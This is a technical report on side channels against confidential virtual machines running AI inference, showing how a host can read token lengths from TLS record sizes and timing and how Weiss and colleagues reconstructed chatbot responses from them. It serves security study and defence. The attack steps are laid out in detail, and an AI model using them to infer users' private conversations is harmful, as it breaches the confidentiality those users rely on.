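# What the Host of a Confidential Virtual Machine Can Learn from Encrypted AI Inference Traffic

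## Confidential virtual machines and streamed AI responses

A virtual machine is a computer built in software. It has its own operating system, memory and disks, and it shares one physical machine with other virtual machines. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines to their customers. A control program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides the hardware among them, and ordinarily it can read and change everything in their memory. For an AI service, that includes every prompt, every response and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make it up.

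A confidential virtual machine is one whose memory the processor encrypts or isolates, so that the hypervisor can run the machine but cannot read that memory. On servers with x86 processors, the two main designs are AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). The protected machine is called the guest. The host is the owner of the physical machine together with its privileged software: the hypervisor, the operating-system kernel, and the programs that emulate disks and network cards for the guest. The guest depends on the host to run but does not trust it. Reshetova and Bilbao note in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that this distrust does not imply bad intent on the host's part. Host software is large and offers many points of attack, and a guest is safer when it has to trust less code.

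AI companies are interested in confidential virtual machines because the alternatives are slow. Purely cryptographic methods, which compute on data that stays encrypted or split between parties, are two to four orders of magnitude slower, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of the field. *OTRO* (2026) lists Meta, Microsoft and Google among the companies now building confidential services for inference, which means running a trained model to answer prompts.

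### What the processor protects

In SEV-SNP, a small separate processor on the same chip generates an encryption key for each guest and never releases it to the host's software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how the hardware then protects the guest's data. The data is plaintext inside the chip. The memory controller encrypts it with the guest's key on the way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. Whenever the guest pauses and the hypervisor takes over, the hardware also encrypts the contents of the guest's registers, the processor's working storage. A table records which guest owns each page of physical memory (a block of 4,096 bytes) and the address where the page belongs. If the host swaps in a different page or an old copy, the guest's next access to it causes a fault.

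TDX provides much the same protection in a different way. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a special software module runs in its own processor mode and manages the separation between host and guest, while the hardware encrypts the guest's memory.

Both designs divide the guest's memory into private pages, which are protected, and shared pages, which are not. The guest uses one bit per page in its own page tables to mark the page as private or shared. It needs some shared pages to communicate with the host.

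SEV-SNP does not stop the host from switching the guest off or starving it of processor time. Bugs in the guest's own software remain exploitable, and the design does not cover invasive physical attacks, such as probing the memory bus. Asad and colleagues point out that this last exclusion divides trust oddly. The cloud company usually both runs the hypervisor and keeps the hardware, so the design protects the guest from the company as hypervisor operator but relies on it to keep the hardware safe.

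### What attestation proves to a user

A remote user cannot see whether any of this protection is switched on. Attestation provides the evidence, and on SEV-SNP it works as follows.

While the guest is starting, the AMD Secure Processor (the small processor that holds the keys) hashes the guest's initial memory page by page into one running digest, called the measurement. Changing a single byte or the order of the pages changes the measurement. Once the guest is running, it can request an attestation report, which contains the measurement and 64 bytes that the guest chooses. The Secure Processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets fused into the chip, and AMD's certificates authenticate that key.

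The 64 free bytes tie the report to a connection. The guest generates a key pair for TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind "https") and puts a hash of the public key into the report. The user's software then checks AMD's signature, compares the measurement with the expected value for the published software, and confirms that the hash matches the key on its open connection. If all three checks pass, the connection ends inside that guest. The same bytes also include a random number from the user, which prevents the replay of an old report. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) gives the usual name for this technique, remote-attestation TLS. On Intel machines, the TDX module issues a report that also carries 64 bytes from the guest. Only the same machine can verify that report, so a separate Intel component converts it into a "Quote" that outsiders can check.

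The measurement covers what the guest loaded at launch, typically the firmware, kernel, start-up files and kernel command line. It does not cover files that the guest reads from disk later, which usually include an AI model's weights. A user who cares which model is answering therefore depends on the measured software to check the weights when it loads them. Researchers have also extracted the secret behind the signing key from first-generation SEV-SNP chips by chaining firmware flaws. That secret is enough to forge signed reports for those chips, although a patch has since blocked the first step of the attack.

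Attestation also does not prove that side channels aren't leaking information, according to Asad and colleagues. A side channel reveals secrets through a system's behaviour, such as how long it takes, rather than through its output. A user can carry out every check correctly and connect to the right software, yet still produce encrypted traffic whose pattern reveals information.

### One prompt and its response

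Suppose, then, that the checks have passed and the user types a question. The user's device and the guest have agreed on encryption keys during the opening exchange of the TLS connection, the handshake. The device encrypts the prompt and sends it. The host receives the packets on its physical network card and passes them to the guest, which holds the keys and decrypts them. (If the operator had ended the TLS connection at some machine in front of the guest, that machine would have the prompt in plaintext, and the protected memory behind it would be of little use. This is why the binding of key to report matters.)

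The model produces its response one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Each token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it, so a long response takes a while. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes how many services stream the response so that users can start reading before it is finished. The server sends each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as the model produces it.

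In the simplest case, the server wraps each token in a small message, with some fixed text that tells the receiving program what it has received. The TLS software in the guest encrypts that message into a TLS record, the basic unit of an encrypted connection, which the guest then sends. A response of 300 tokens therefore leaves as roughly 300 small records, spread over the seconds the model needs to write it. An observer can see the size and time of each step of the response. If the server sent the whole text at once, the observer would see one burst and learn its total size.

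### Why traffic passes through bounce buffers

That record has to leave the guest's private memory, which creates an unavoidable gap in the design. The guest's network card and disk are normally virtual devices. The guest's driver posts a request, and the host's software, or hardware the host controls, carries it out.

Devices use direct memory access to read and write memory without passing each byte through the processor, but they cannot access private pages this way. On SEV-SNP, the memory controller picks the decryption key by a tag that identifies the guest, and an ordinary device carries no such tag. A hardware check also blocks devices from accessing private pages. TDX also requires every page used for direct memory access to be shared, as Shutemov (2022) explains in *x86/kvm*, the Linux change that introduced this arrangement for TDX guests.

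Linux solves the problem with a bounce buffer, a region of shared memory through which all such data passes. To send a token, the TLS software encrypts the message in private memory, the guest's kernel copies the finished record into the bounce buffer, and the virtual network card picks it up there and sends it on. An incoming prompt takes the same path in reverse. The virtual disk also uses the bounce buffer, but the guest encrypts what it writes with a disk-encryption system such as LUKS. When the guest reads from the disk, the ciphertext arrives in the bounce buffer, and the guest copies it into private memory and decrypts it.

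The processor does not protect the bounce buffer, so the host can read every byte in it. The data there is secret only because software in the guest encrypted it first. Confidentiality therefore depends on two separate mechanisms, the hardware's protection of private memory and the TLS or LUKS encryption of data that passes through the buffer.

The disk matters for a chatbot because, as Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) note in *CVM-Store*, an inference service reads tens of gigabytes of model weights from storage at each cold start. They found that, with the standard Linux storage path, confidential virtual machines reached at most 90% of the write speed and 77% of the read speed of ordinary ones, mainly because each operation needs at least two extra copies in memory.

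Newer hardware can avoid the bounce buffer by using an industry standard called TDISP. The device proves its identity to the guest, the link between them is encrypted, and the device can then access the guest's private memory directly. The processor, the device and the guest must all support TDISP, and Sommer and colleagues found that it was not yet widely available in late 2026. It would give streamed responses only limited protection, because a trusted network card still has to send each record into the cloud company's own network.

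Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), so data must also travel between the guest and the GPU. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a confidential mode that isolates their memory too, but this does not remove the need for those transfers. *EnclaveX* (2026), which ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in a TDX guest with such a GPU, reports that every transfer requires extra copies between trusted and untrusted memory.

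### How large an encrypted record is

Modern TLS ciphers encrypt a message of any length without rounding it up. McDonald and Bar Or state the consequence as a rule:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a constant. For TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, the constant is easy to take apart. The IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, fixes the layout of the record, and McGrew (2008), in *Authenticated Encryption*, gives the length of the tag for AES-GCM, a common cipher.

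| Part of the record | Bytes | Readable by the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Header: record type (1), version number (2), length (2) | 5 | Yes |
| The message itself | n | No |
| Content type, which tells the receiver what kind of message this is | 1 | No |
| Authentication tag, which lets the receiver detect tampering | 16 | Yes, but it looks random |

A message of n bytes becomes a record of n + 22 bytes unless the sender adds padding, which TLS 1.3 allows but does not require. If the fixed text around each token takes up 120 bytes, a three-letter token produces a 145-byte record and an eight-letter token produces a 150-byte record. Encryption preserves this five-byte difference, which attacks use to recover token lengths.

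The host can work out the message's exact size from the header, without measuring anything. The header is unencrypted, and its length field holds the size of everything after it, which is n + 17, so the host only has to subtract 17. How the network splits the stream into packets hardly matters, because the headers mark where each record begins and ends.

Older ciphers that worked in fixed blocks hid a message's length slightly better, because they padded it to a multiple of, say, 16 bytes. The three-letter and the eight-letter token would often have come out the same size. This was a by-product of how the ciphers worked and wasn't designed as a defence.

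TLS is designed to prevent an outsider from reading a record or altering it unnoticed, and the rule for sizes allows neither, so none of this is a flaw in the encryption. The IETF acknowledges in the standard that TLS is susceptible to attacks based on the length and timing of packets. The standard provides no specific defence and leaves it to applications to use the padding. The IETF's reason for this restraint is that robust defences would probably delay packets and increase traffic.

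### Content and metadata

Responsibility for this exposure is somewhat divided. Asad and colleagues say SEV-SNP is not designed to prevent timing leaks. Reshetova and Bilbao, writing for guest kernel developers, include "any possible side-channels" in the attack surface those developers must defend. The TLS standard leaves the problem to the application. Forough and colleagues list leakage during token-by-token generation among the field's open problems.

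These layers protect content, including the words of the prompt and response, the model weights, and the files on the disk. They leave metadata visible, meaning facts about a message other than its content. The host has to deliver each record and serve each disk read, so it necessarily handles the size of the data, the time it passes, the number of messages, and the network address a record is going to or the disk location the guest is reading.

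## What the host can record and change

The host collects the guest's outgoing packets from shared memory, where the two keep a queue for each direction. To send a packet, the guest's driver writes the packet's location and length into the outgoing queue and notifies the virtual network card if it is idle. The notification pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor cannot read the guest's registers then, but it still receives a code for why the guest paused, as Asad and colleagues describe. The host can therefore tell that the guest is sending something before looking at the packet.

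Such devices follow a standard called virtio, and *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats them as typical for a confidential guest. Some guests instead use a physical network card that the host has assigned to them. On the first version of TDX, such a card must still exchange data through shared memory (Kleen and Reshetova, *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*). With an assigned card, packets need not pass through the host's software one by one, but the host's owner usually also owns the card and the switch behind it, and can record the traffic there.

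### What one packet reveals

In the earlier example, the three-letter token left the guest in a 145-byte TLS record. The host can read the following about it without decrypting anything.

| Information | Where the host finds it | What it shows here |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The queue that holds the packet | The guest is sending |
| Time | The host's own clock | When the guest handed the packet over |
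| Packet length | The entry in the queue | 145 bytes plus the network headers |
| Segment size | A short header that the driver puts in front of the packet | Whether the card should cut the data up, and into what lengths |
| Addresses | The IP header | The guest, and the user or whatever machine stands in between |
| Connection | The port numbers in the TCP header, together with the addresses | Which connection the packet belongs to |
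| Position | The TCP sequence number | How far the connection has got, and whether this is a repeat |
| Record length | The TLS header | 140, so the message inside has 123 bytes |

Researchers usually assume an attacker with less information than the host has. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) represents a trace as a list of triples (tᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ), the time, size and direction of packet i, and omits all addresses. The host can add to each triple the packet's connection and the length of each record inside the packet, and it can do this for every guest on the machine at once.

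### Cutting and merging packets

A packet on an ordinary network carries at most about 1,460 bytes of TCP data. Splitting longer data into packets takes processor time, so guests usually leave it to the network card, a technique called segmentation offload. If a guest sends a whole answer as one record of 16,022 bytes, it queues one large buffer along with the segment size it wants, and the card splits the buffer into eleven packets. The host sees the whole buffer before it is split, while an eavesdropper on the network has to reassemble the packets.

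The host's network card or kernel often merges small incoming packets into larger ones before the guest receives them. The host can record the packets before it merges them, or turn merging off.

A streamed token is too short to need splitting across packets, but the guest may merge it with its neighbours. Under Nagle's algorithm, the guest's kernel holds back small amounts of data while earlier data is unacknowledged. If the model produces a token every 20 milliseconds and an acknowledgement takes 80 milliseconds to come back, about four records leave together. An observer can still read each record's length from its TLS header, but all four have the same send time. This merging happens inside the guest, so the host sees no more of it than an eavesdropper does. Many servers turn the algorithm off when they stream because it makes text arrive in bursts.

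If the application puts several tokens into one record, an observer can determine only their total character length, as *NetEcho* (2025), a study of attacks on streamed conversations, points out. Services that use HTTP/3 have no readable record headers. HTTP/3 runs over QUIC, which encrypts most of its own headers, so the observer has to work with the size of whole packets.

### Three observers of one response

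The same response passes several parties on its way to the user, and each of them gets a slightly different view.

| Observer | When it sees a record | Whose traffic it sees | What it can disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's internet provider | After the journey across the internet | Its subscribers' traffic, to every service they use | The subscriber's line |
| A router in the data centre | After the machine's own queues and part of the local network | Traffic of many machines | The routes it serves |
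| The host | When the guest hands it over | Traffic of every guest on the machine | The network, and also the guests' processor time, memory, disks and interrupts |

The host, a router in the data centre and the provider can all work out the same record sizes. They differ mainly in how accurately they can measure timing. Suppose one token takes 20 milliseconds to produce and the next takes 25. If the path to the user adds a random delay of up to 10 milliseconds to each packet, the provider cannot tell from one observation which token took longer. The host records both packets before the network delays them. A router in the data centre records nearly the same timings as the host, since delays there are usually well below a millisecond.

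The times the host records don't depend only on the model's work. The guest's operating system shares the processors between programs, and the model slows down when it serves more people. Both effects alter the timing before a packet reaches the queue, and they affect all three observers alike.

The internet provider knows the subscriber's name and sees what else that household does online, such as which website someone opened just before asking a chatbot a question, whereas the host sees only traffic that reaches its own machines.

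### How the host can interfere

So far this report has treated the host as a passive observer, which records traffic without changing it. An active observer changes the traffic or the conditions that produce it, then records the result.

The designs leave the host a lot of room for this because none of them guarantees availability to the guest. Reshetova and Bilbao write that the host keeps full control over the guest's processor time, memory and network bandwidth, and they place denial-of-service attacks outside the threat model for that reason. Google's 2026 security review of TDX 1.5 likewise notes that availability is not among the security objectives. Asad and colleagues add that a hypervisor can pause, resume, snapshot and migrate a guest at will. Guaranteeing availability would make little sense when the host can shut the guest down, but without that guarantee the host may also slow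 the guest briefly, for example for 50 milliseconds, at a moment it chooses.

The following uses of these powers are inferences, not reported attacks. The host could hold back other users' requests so that the model processes only one prompt and its timing is less noisy. It could break a connection halfway through a response and, if the user's software resends the prompt, record a second trace of it. It could also forge TCP acknowledgements, which TLS does not protect. An early acknowledgement would keep Nagle's algorithm in the guest from merging records, so the guest would again send each token separately.

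The host has even finer control inside the machine, where server processors let the hypervisor decide how much cache and memory bandwidth each guest gets. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) acknowledges that a malicious hypervisor might use these controls to spy on SEV-SNP guests. When a model runs on the processor, producing each token requires reading most of the model's weights from memory, so capping memory bandwidth also lengthens the gaps between tokens.

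The host also decides which guests share a machine. It can place its target among guests that do little, or run a guest of its own alongside. *TDXploit* describes an attack that uses a second guest controlled by the attacker. Intel had added a defence against single-stepping, a technique in which the host interrupts a guest after every instruction. The attack used the second guest to work out the defence's internal state, and could then single-step with more than 99.99% accuracy, which was higher than without the defence.

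A guest can notice some of this. Kleen and Reshetova explain that the TDX module guarantees the guest a steadily advancing clock, so the guest can measure how much time it has lost, but it cannot easily tell whether an attack or a busy machine caused the loss. The host also fully controls the timer that is supposed to wake the guest at a chosen moment, which is a problem for any defence that relies on sending packets at exact times.

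### A rate limit as a watermark

*ActiveFlowMark* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what an outsider can do with bandwidth alone against the anonymity network Tor. Tor passes traffic through a chain of relays so that no single relay knows both the user and the website. The study tested an attacker who controls a network gateway near the user and some of the exit relays, where traffic leaves Tor. The attacker wants to know whether a stream at an exit belongs to that user.

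At the gateway, a limiter slowly raises and lowers the permitted data rate in a sine, square or triangular wave. For the sine wave, the rate at time t is

r(t) = max(r_base + A sin(2πft + φ), r_min)

where r_base is the average rate, A the height of the wave, f its frequency and φ its starting point. The minimum r_min is there because Tor connections stall if the limiter squeezes them too hard. Random delays disturb individual packets but mostly average out over a slow wave, so some of the pattern survives the trip through the relays. A neural network at the other end then looks for it. On real Tor traffic it told marked streams from unmarked ones with an F1 score of 99.65%, and it identified the type of wave with 97.5%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of marked streams caught.) The second score comes from a small, curated dataset.

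Padding does little against this. Suppose a guest pads every token's record to 400 bytes and sends 50 a second, or 20,000 bytes a second. The host limits traffic to 10,000 bytes a second for two seconds, then lifts the limit for two seconds. Half of the records sent in the first phase wait in a queue, and they rush out in the second. Someone further along the route sees slow and fast phases even though all records are the same size, because the host still controls how many bytes get through. Dummy messages don't prevent this either, since they wait in the same queue. Fan and colleagues are more cautious, writing that padding alone "may not fully remove" the pattern in the settings they evaluated.

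The Tor watermarking attack is only an analogy for confidential guests, because Tor is not an AI service and the attack needs a second observer at the far end. The attack can link the two ends of a connection, but it reveals nothing about content. The host is already at one end and often sees the user's address. A watermark would become useful to the host if a relay hid the user's address and the host, or someone cooperating with it, could also watch traffic near the user.

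### Do network attacks carry over to the host?

Most published attacks on streamed AI responses assume an attacker on the network. To conclude that they would work at least as well for the host, we must assume that the host sees at least as much as a network attacker, can separate one user's traffic from another's, and can get labelled traces to train on.

The claim about visibility has a firm basis when the user's TLS connection ends inside the guest. The attack by McDonald and Bar Or, for example, needs the sequence of packet sizes and the gaps between arrivals, and the host has both. There is also a general argument. Let S be the secret, such as the topic of a prompt, X the host's trace, and Y the trace recorded by the user's internet provider. If the network in between only delays, drops and recuts packets, and does so regardless of S, then whatever Y reveals about S must already be in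 X. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality:

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; X)

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The best possible attack on the host's trace is therefore at least as good as the best possible attack on the provider's trace. But a particular classifier may do worse on the host's trace. For example, one trained on packets captured near users might do badly on the host's cleaner timings until the host retrains it or adds artificial delays to its own trace.

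Whether the host can separate users is less certain. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the attacker can correctly divide the traffic into individual interactions, but a host's ability to do that depends on how the service is built.

A guest that serves one user is the easiest for the host to analyze, because every packet belongs to the same person and nobody else's requests disturb the timing. Jo and colleagues study this arrangement, in which each user rents a confidential guest and runs a private AI service in it. Such guests can also be slow, which helps the host. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model running on ordinary processors took about 11 seconds per request. If the guest handles requests one at a time, the pauses show where each response begins and ends.

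A guest that serves many users over separate connections is nearly as easy to monitor as one that serves a single user, because the host can sort the packets by address and port number. The users' requests may slow each other down, which makes the timing noisier, but the host can still see the record sizes for each connection separately.

Conversations are harder for the host to separate when many users share one connection. Large services often put a gateway in front of their servers, and the gateway may use HTTP/2 to carry many conversations over a single encrypted connection. The number that identifies each conversation is encrypted. With 20 responses under way at 50 tokens a second each, the host sees 1,000 unlabeled records a second. Servers commonly advance all current responses by one token at each step, so the records would tend to come in clusters, and the host could roughly estimate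 the number of active users from the size of a cluster. Matching each record to a response is harder. It might be possible if the server always wrote its responses in the same order, but that is speculation. Interfering with the traffic doesn't help much, because the host can only slow the connection as a whole. On Tor, Fan and colleagues likewise had to slow a user's whole connection, which may carry several circuits (separate paths through the relays).

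The data-processing inequality also no longer applies here, because the gateway decrypts the conversation numbers and uses them to send each response to the right user. The user's internet provider sees one response by itself while the host sees a mixture of responses, so the provider may learn more than the host.

If a gateway outside the guest ends the user's TLS connection and forwards plaintext through equipment the host controls, the host can read the messages without traffic analysis, though the attestation check described earlier would reveal this. A more careful service adds a second layer of encryption that only the guest can remove, and the gateway removes only the outer layer. The host then sees the gateway's address instead of the user's, but it still sees the encrypted messages as they leave the guest, before the gateway can merge or delay them.

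The host can usually obtain training traces. If the service is open to the public, the host can become a customer, send prompts on known topics and record the traces at the same point where it will later watch other people. A private guest won't accept the host's requests, but Jo and colleagues assume that the attacker has a full copy of the model's weights, because many private services use public models. The host could then run its own copy on identical hardware and produce as many labelled traces as it wants. Attestation makes this easier where a service publishes its software so that users can check the measurement. Secret instructions or a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises a model, would make the copy inexact, so its responses would differ in content and length.

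The argument is therefore strong for guests with one user and for guests that users reach directly, but doubtful for guests behind a shared connection. Searches have found no published experiment that tests this argument by recording streamed tokens in network traffic at the hypervisor of a confidential guest. Pouryousef and colleagues captured their single-user traffic at the client's end. Researchers who attacked confidential guests from the host used other evidence. Jo and colleagues used memory accesses and disk reads. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered prompts from memory accesses alone, as *OTRO* recounts. The guest that Jo and colleagues attacked also had a virtual network card, so the missing experiment would not need unusual equipment.

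### What the chipmakers and kernel developers promise

AMD set out the threat model for SEV-SNP in a white paper, *Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (2020). It treats the hypervisor as fully untrusted and possibly malicious, and advises guests to protect network data with software encryption such as HTTPS. The list of threats covers memory, registers, interrupts and several side channels inside the processor, but not the size or timing of network traffic.

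AMD's closest discussion of this problem is a paragraph on fingerprinting, which means working out what code a guest is running from its access patterns and performance counters. SEV-SNP does not protect against fingerprinting. AMD's reason is that the data in a guest is typically more sensitive than the code, so it matters less if the host learns which database program is running than if it learns what is in the database. That reasoning doesn't apply to streamed responses, because the pattern of a response depends on its words, which are the data.

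AMD has since kept to this position. In 2026 it ruled the attacks through cache and bandwidth controls out of scope, as it did those in *SNPeek* (2026), its reply to researchers who had built a toolkit for spying on guests from the host. The company pointed out that its newer Zen 5 processors can hide encrypted memory and performance counters from the hypervisor, but neither feature affects what a virtual network card reveals. In both notices AMD advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, which take equally long whatever secret they handle, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Software that follows this advice can still send a longer record for a longer word.

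Intel's position is similar. Kleen and Reshetova write that the untrusted host controls the virtio devices and that applications must protect the confidentiality and integrity of their data, for example with TLS. Their table of threats includes a host that manipulates the guest's clock, random numbers or interrupts, but not one that measures the guest's packets. When Intel's developers presented the document on a Linux mailing list, Christophe de Dinechin of Red Hat asked about timing attacks in general and suggested listing them as out of scope. In its 2026 announcement on *TDXRay*, Intel described what that attack observes, such as cache behaviour and timing, as "architecturally permitted" and said that software inside the guest can prevent the leak. Hornetz and colleagues object that this shifts the burden of prevention to application developers, who lack practical tools even for assessing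 what their software leaks.

The Linux kernel's threat model comes closest to covering traffic. Reshetova and Bilbao count any possible side channel as part of the attack surface, and they also list attacks on data in transit between the guest and its devices, over which the host has full control. But the threats they name there concern the data's confidentiality, integrity and freshness, and the two assets they aim to protect are the guest kernel's execution and its private memory. They do not mention packet sizes or timing.

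## Reading token lengths from encrypted record sizes

If a service sends one token per message, the host can turn the sizes in the record headers into the token-length sequence, which is the list of character lengths of the response's tokens, in order. For a response with tokens r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, the sequence is

T = (|r₁|, |r₂|, …, |rₙ|)

where |rᵢ| is the number of characters in token i. Spaces count. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, usually attach the space before a word to the word itself, so " have" has length 5.

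Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, described this leak in the chatbots of early 2024 and trained a language model to turn the sequences of token lengths back into text. Their attacker eavesdropped on the network, but a host would do the same calculation.

### From record sizes to lengths

Suppose a server wraps each token in an envelope of 180 bytes of fixed text, and TLS adds its usual 22 bytes. A user asks for help writing to a doctor, and the response begins "I have a rash".

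| Token | Characters | Message (bytes) | Record (bytes) | Length field in the header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 1 | 181 | 203 | 198 |
| " have" | 5 | 185 | 207 | 202 |
| " a" | 2 | 182 | 204 | 199 |
| " rash" | 5 | 185 | 207 | 202 |

An observer who knows the overhead subtracts 202 from each record size and gets 1, 5, 2, 5.

The easiest way to learn the size of the envelope is to use the service as a customer and look at one's own decrypted messages. An observer who can't do that can assume that the smallest record carries a one-character token, such as a full stop. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes a response from the company's own AI service about Portugal, which began with a 95-byte packet for "Port" and a 93-byte packet for "ug". Subtracting the token's length from either packet's size gives an overhead of 91 bytes.

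Many services in early 2024 used a different format, in which each message repeated the whole response so far. The records in the example would then have 203, 208, 210 and 215 bytes. The observer subtracts each size from the next:

tᵢ = |mᵢ| − |mᵢ₋₁|

where |mᵢ| is the size of message i. This gives 5, 2, 5 without any knowledge of the envelope, which cancels out. Only the first token's length still requires it. ChatGPT's web page sent such messages over QUIC and split any message above 1,172 bytes across several packets. Weiss and colleagues could still put the messages back together, because the splitting followed a fixed pattern.

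### What breaks the subtraction

When a record holds several tokens, the observer may learn only their combined length. If the server sends " have a" in one message, the 209-byte record reveals that it holds seven characters. These could be a five-character token and a two-character one, in either order, or a single long token. Some services repeat the envelope for each token, which can also reveal the number of tokens. *NetEcho* describes an 804-byte packet from DeepSeek's API, the interface through which other programs use the model. With 264 bytes of envelope per token, the packet must hold three tokens with 12 characters between them, since 804 − 3 × 264 = 12. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) points out that the number of tokens per message can also change during a response with speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and checking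 them together.

**Variable fields in the envelope.** Some services include a running token count in every message. When the count goes from 9 to 10, the message grows by a byte, so its token looks one character too long. An observer can correct for this by keeping the same count. If the count includes the prompt's tokens, the correction is a little harder, because the observer has to estimate the prompt's length to know when the total passes 999. Microsoft's Copilot put web addresses and other data of varying length before the response. This hid the first two tokens, so Weiss and colleagues had to train a separate model that worked without them.

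A compressor that remembers earlier messages replaces repeated text with short references. The envelope shrinks to almost nothing, and " rash" takes fewer bytes the second time it appears. Record size then depends on the earlier text of the response as well as the current token, so subtracting a fixed envelope size gives the wrong token lengths. Weiss and colleagues warn that compression may still not stop the leak completely.

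**Multi-byte characters.** A record's size gives the number of bytes, which equals the number of characters only for plain English text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, "é" takes two bytes and most emoji take four. JSON, which most services use for their messages, also turns a line break or a quotation mark into two characters. These differences complicate the attack but don't prevent it, since an attacker can train on byte lengths. Sometimes, though, a token holds only part of a character, and a server that waits for the rest will send several tokens together.

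The observer also needs to know which tokenizer the model uses. *NetEcho* gives the example of "severability", which DeepSeek's tokenizer splits into pieces of 5 and 7 characters and GPT's into pieces of 2, 3 and 7.

### Why lengths alone are ambiguous

The token lengths 1, 5, 2, 5 fit both "I have a rash" and "I need a loan". Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ____ and a _____", where the blanks stand for a four-letter and a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 of the first and 905 of the second, so nearly 800,000 sentences fit. A whole paragraph has far more possibilities.

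As a rough estimate, identifying one token among 100,000 equally likely ones takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits of information. If token lengths took ten equally likely values, each record would supply log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The attacker has to get the rest from the predictability of language. For example, far fewer than 100,000 tokens are plausible after "I have a", so the attacker needs fewer bits to identify the next one, and knowing its length rules out most of the candidates.

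### How Weiss and colleagues narrowed the possibilities

The attack first locates the response in the traffic. This was easy with ChatGPT because its traffic had a fixed 4,200-byte opening and a 71-byte jump in message size at the end.

The program next cuts the sequence into segments of roughly one sentence. A word's token includes the space before it, so even "a" has length 2 inside a sentence, and a token of length 1 is almost certainly punctuation. The program cuts at each of these tokens, then joins any segment of fewer than ten tokens to the next one. Commas and full stops both have length 1, so the program cannot distinguish them, and many segments are only parts of sentences.

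A language model then translates each segment into text. The researchers started from T5, an existing model suited to translation, and added a new symbol for each token length. For the sentence "I need more details about your rash." the input is 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1, and the model learns to produce the sentence from those symbols.

The attack uses two such models. One guesses only the first segment, since assistants tend to open their responses in a few stock ways. The other guesses each later segment from the token lengths and the text already guessed for the previous segment. If the previous sentence was about how to apply an itch cream, for example, the next may be about how often to use it. A wrong guess for one segment can therefore mislead the model on the next. Each model makes several attempts at a segment, and the program keeps the one with the highest model confidence.

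Weiss and colleagues trained their models on UltraChat, a public collection of 1.5 million AI-generated conversations. They used the first response from each of the 570,000 general inquiries, setting aside 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Training took about two days for the first model and ten for the second on an Nvidia RTX 6000, a workstation graphics card, so an attacker doesn't need unusual resources.

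Most of the attack's success came from knowing the assistant's style. The model trained on the assistant's own responses identified the topic of about 53% of first segments. The same design trained on ordinary web text identified about 5%, and off-the-shelf language models identified 0.07%. The paper compares this to a known-plaintext attack in cryptography, in which the attacker already has examples of the secret text. Here the examples are other responses from the same assistant.

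### Success criterion and results

The researchers score a guess by converting the original and the reconstruction into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and computing the cosine similarity φ between them. φ ranges from −1 to 1, and identical texts score 1. The researchers count a score above 0.5 as a success, meaning that the attack found the topic, and a score above 0.9 as an accurate reconstruction.

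The lower threshold is generous because it counts guesses as successes even when they get important details wrong. For "Alcohol consumption can have a harmful effect on liver function", the attack produced a sentence that ended with "sleep patterns" instead, which scored 0.66. Someone reading that guess would learn that the user had asked about alcohol and health, but not about the liver. In another success, which scored 0.53, "mental focus and productivity" became "weight loss and inflammation". The researchers did check the threshold by showing 50 sentence pairs to 100 people, most of whom judged that a guess scoring above about 0.5 revealed the content or topic of the original.

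The most quoted results come from the preprint that Weiss and colleagues posted in March 2024, which reports reconstructing 29% of responses and inferring the topic of 55%. The version they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August gives 27% and 53%. In both versions, these figures apply only to the first segments of responses, although the abstracts refer simply to "responses".

| Measure | March 2024 preprint | August 2024 conference version |
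|---|---|---|
| First segment, topic found (φ > 0.5) | 54.5% | 52.8% |
| First segment, accurate (φ > 0.9) | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| First segment, every character correct | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Whole response, topic found (φ > 0.5) | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Whole response, accurate (φ > 0.9) | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| Whole response, every character correct | 0.3% | 1.1% |

For the conference version, the researchers removed test prompts that closely resembled training prompts. This may explain why scores on first segments fell slightly, but scores for accurate whole responses rose, so something else must have changed too. The attack often revealed a conversation's subject but rarely its full text.

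The conference version also tests the attack on traffic from four services. The table shows how often the attack found the topic of the first segment when the service sent tokens separately and when it sometimes grouped them, which happened at busy times of day.

| Service | Without occasional grouping | With occasional grouping |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in the browser | 38.2% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT marketplace | 53.0% | 50.3% |
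| OpenAI's API | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot in the browser | 40.9% | 30.2% |

OpenAI's API always sent tokens in pairs, which explains its low and constant score. The attack worked on Copilot even though the attack models had never trained on Copilot's responses, because assistants wrote similarly enough for an attack trained on one to work on another.

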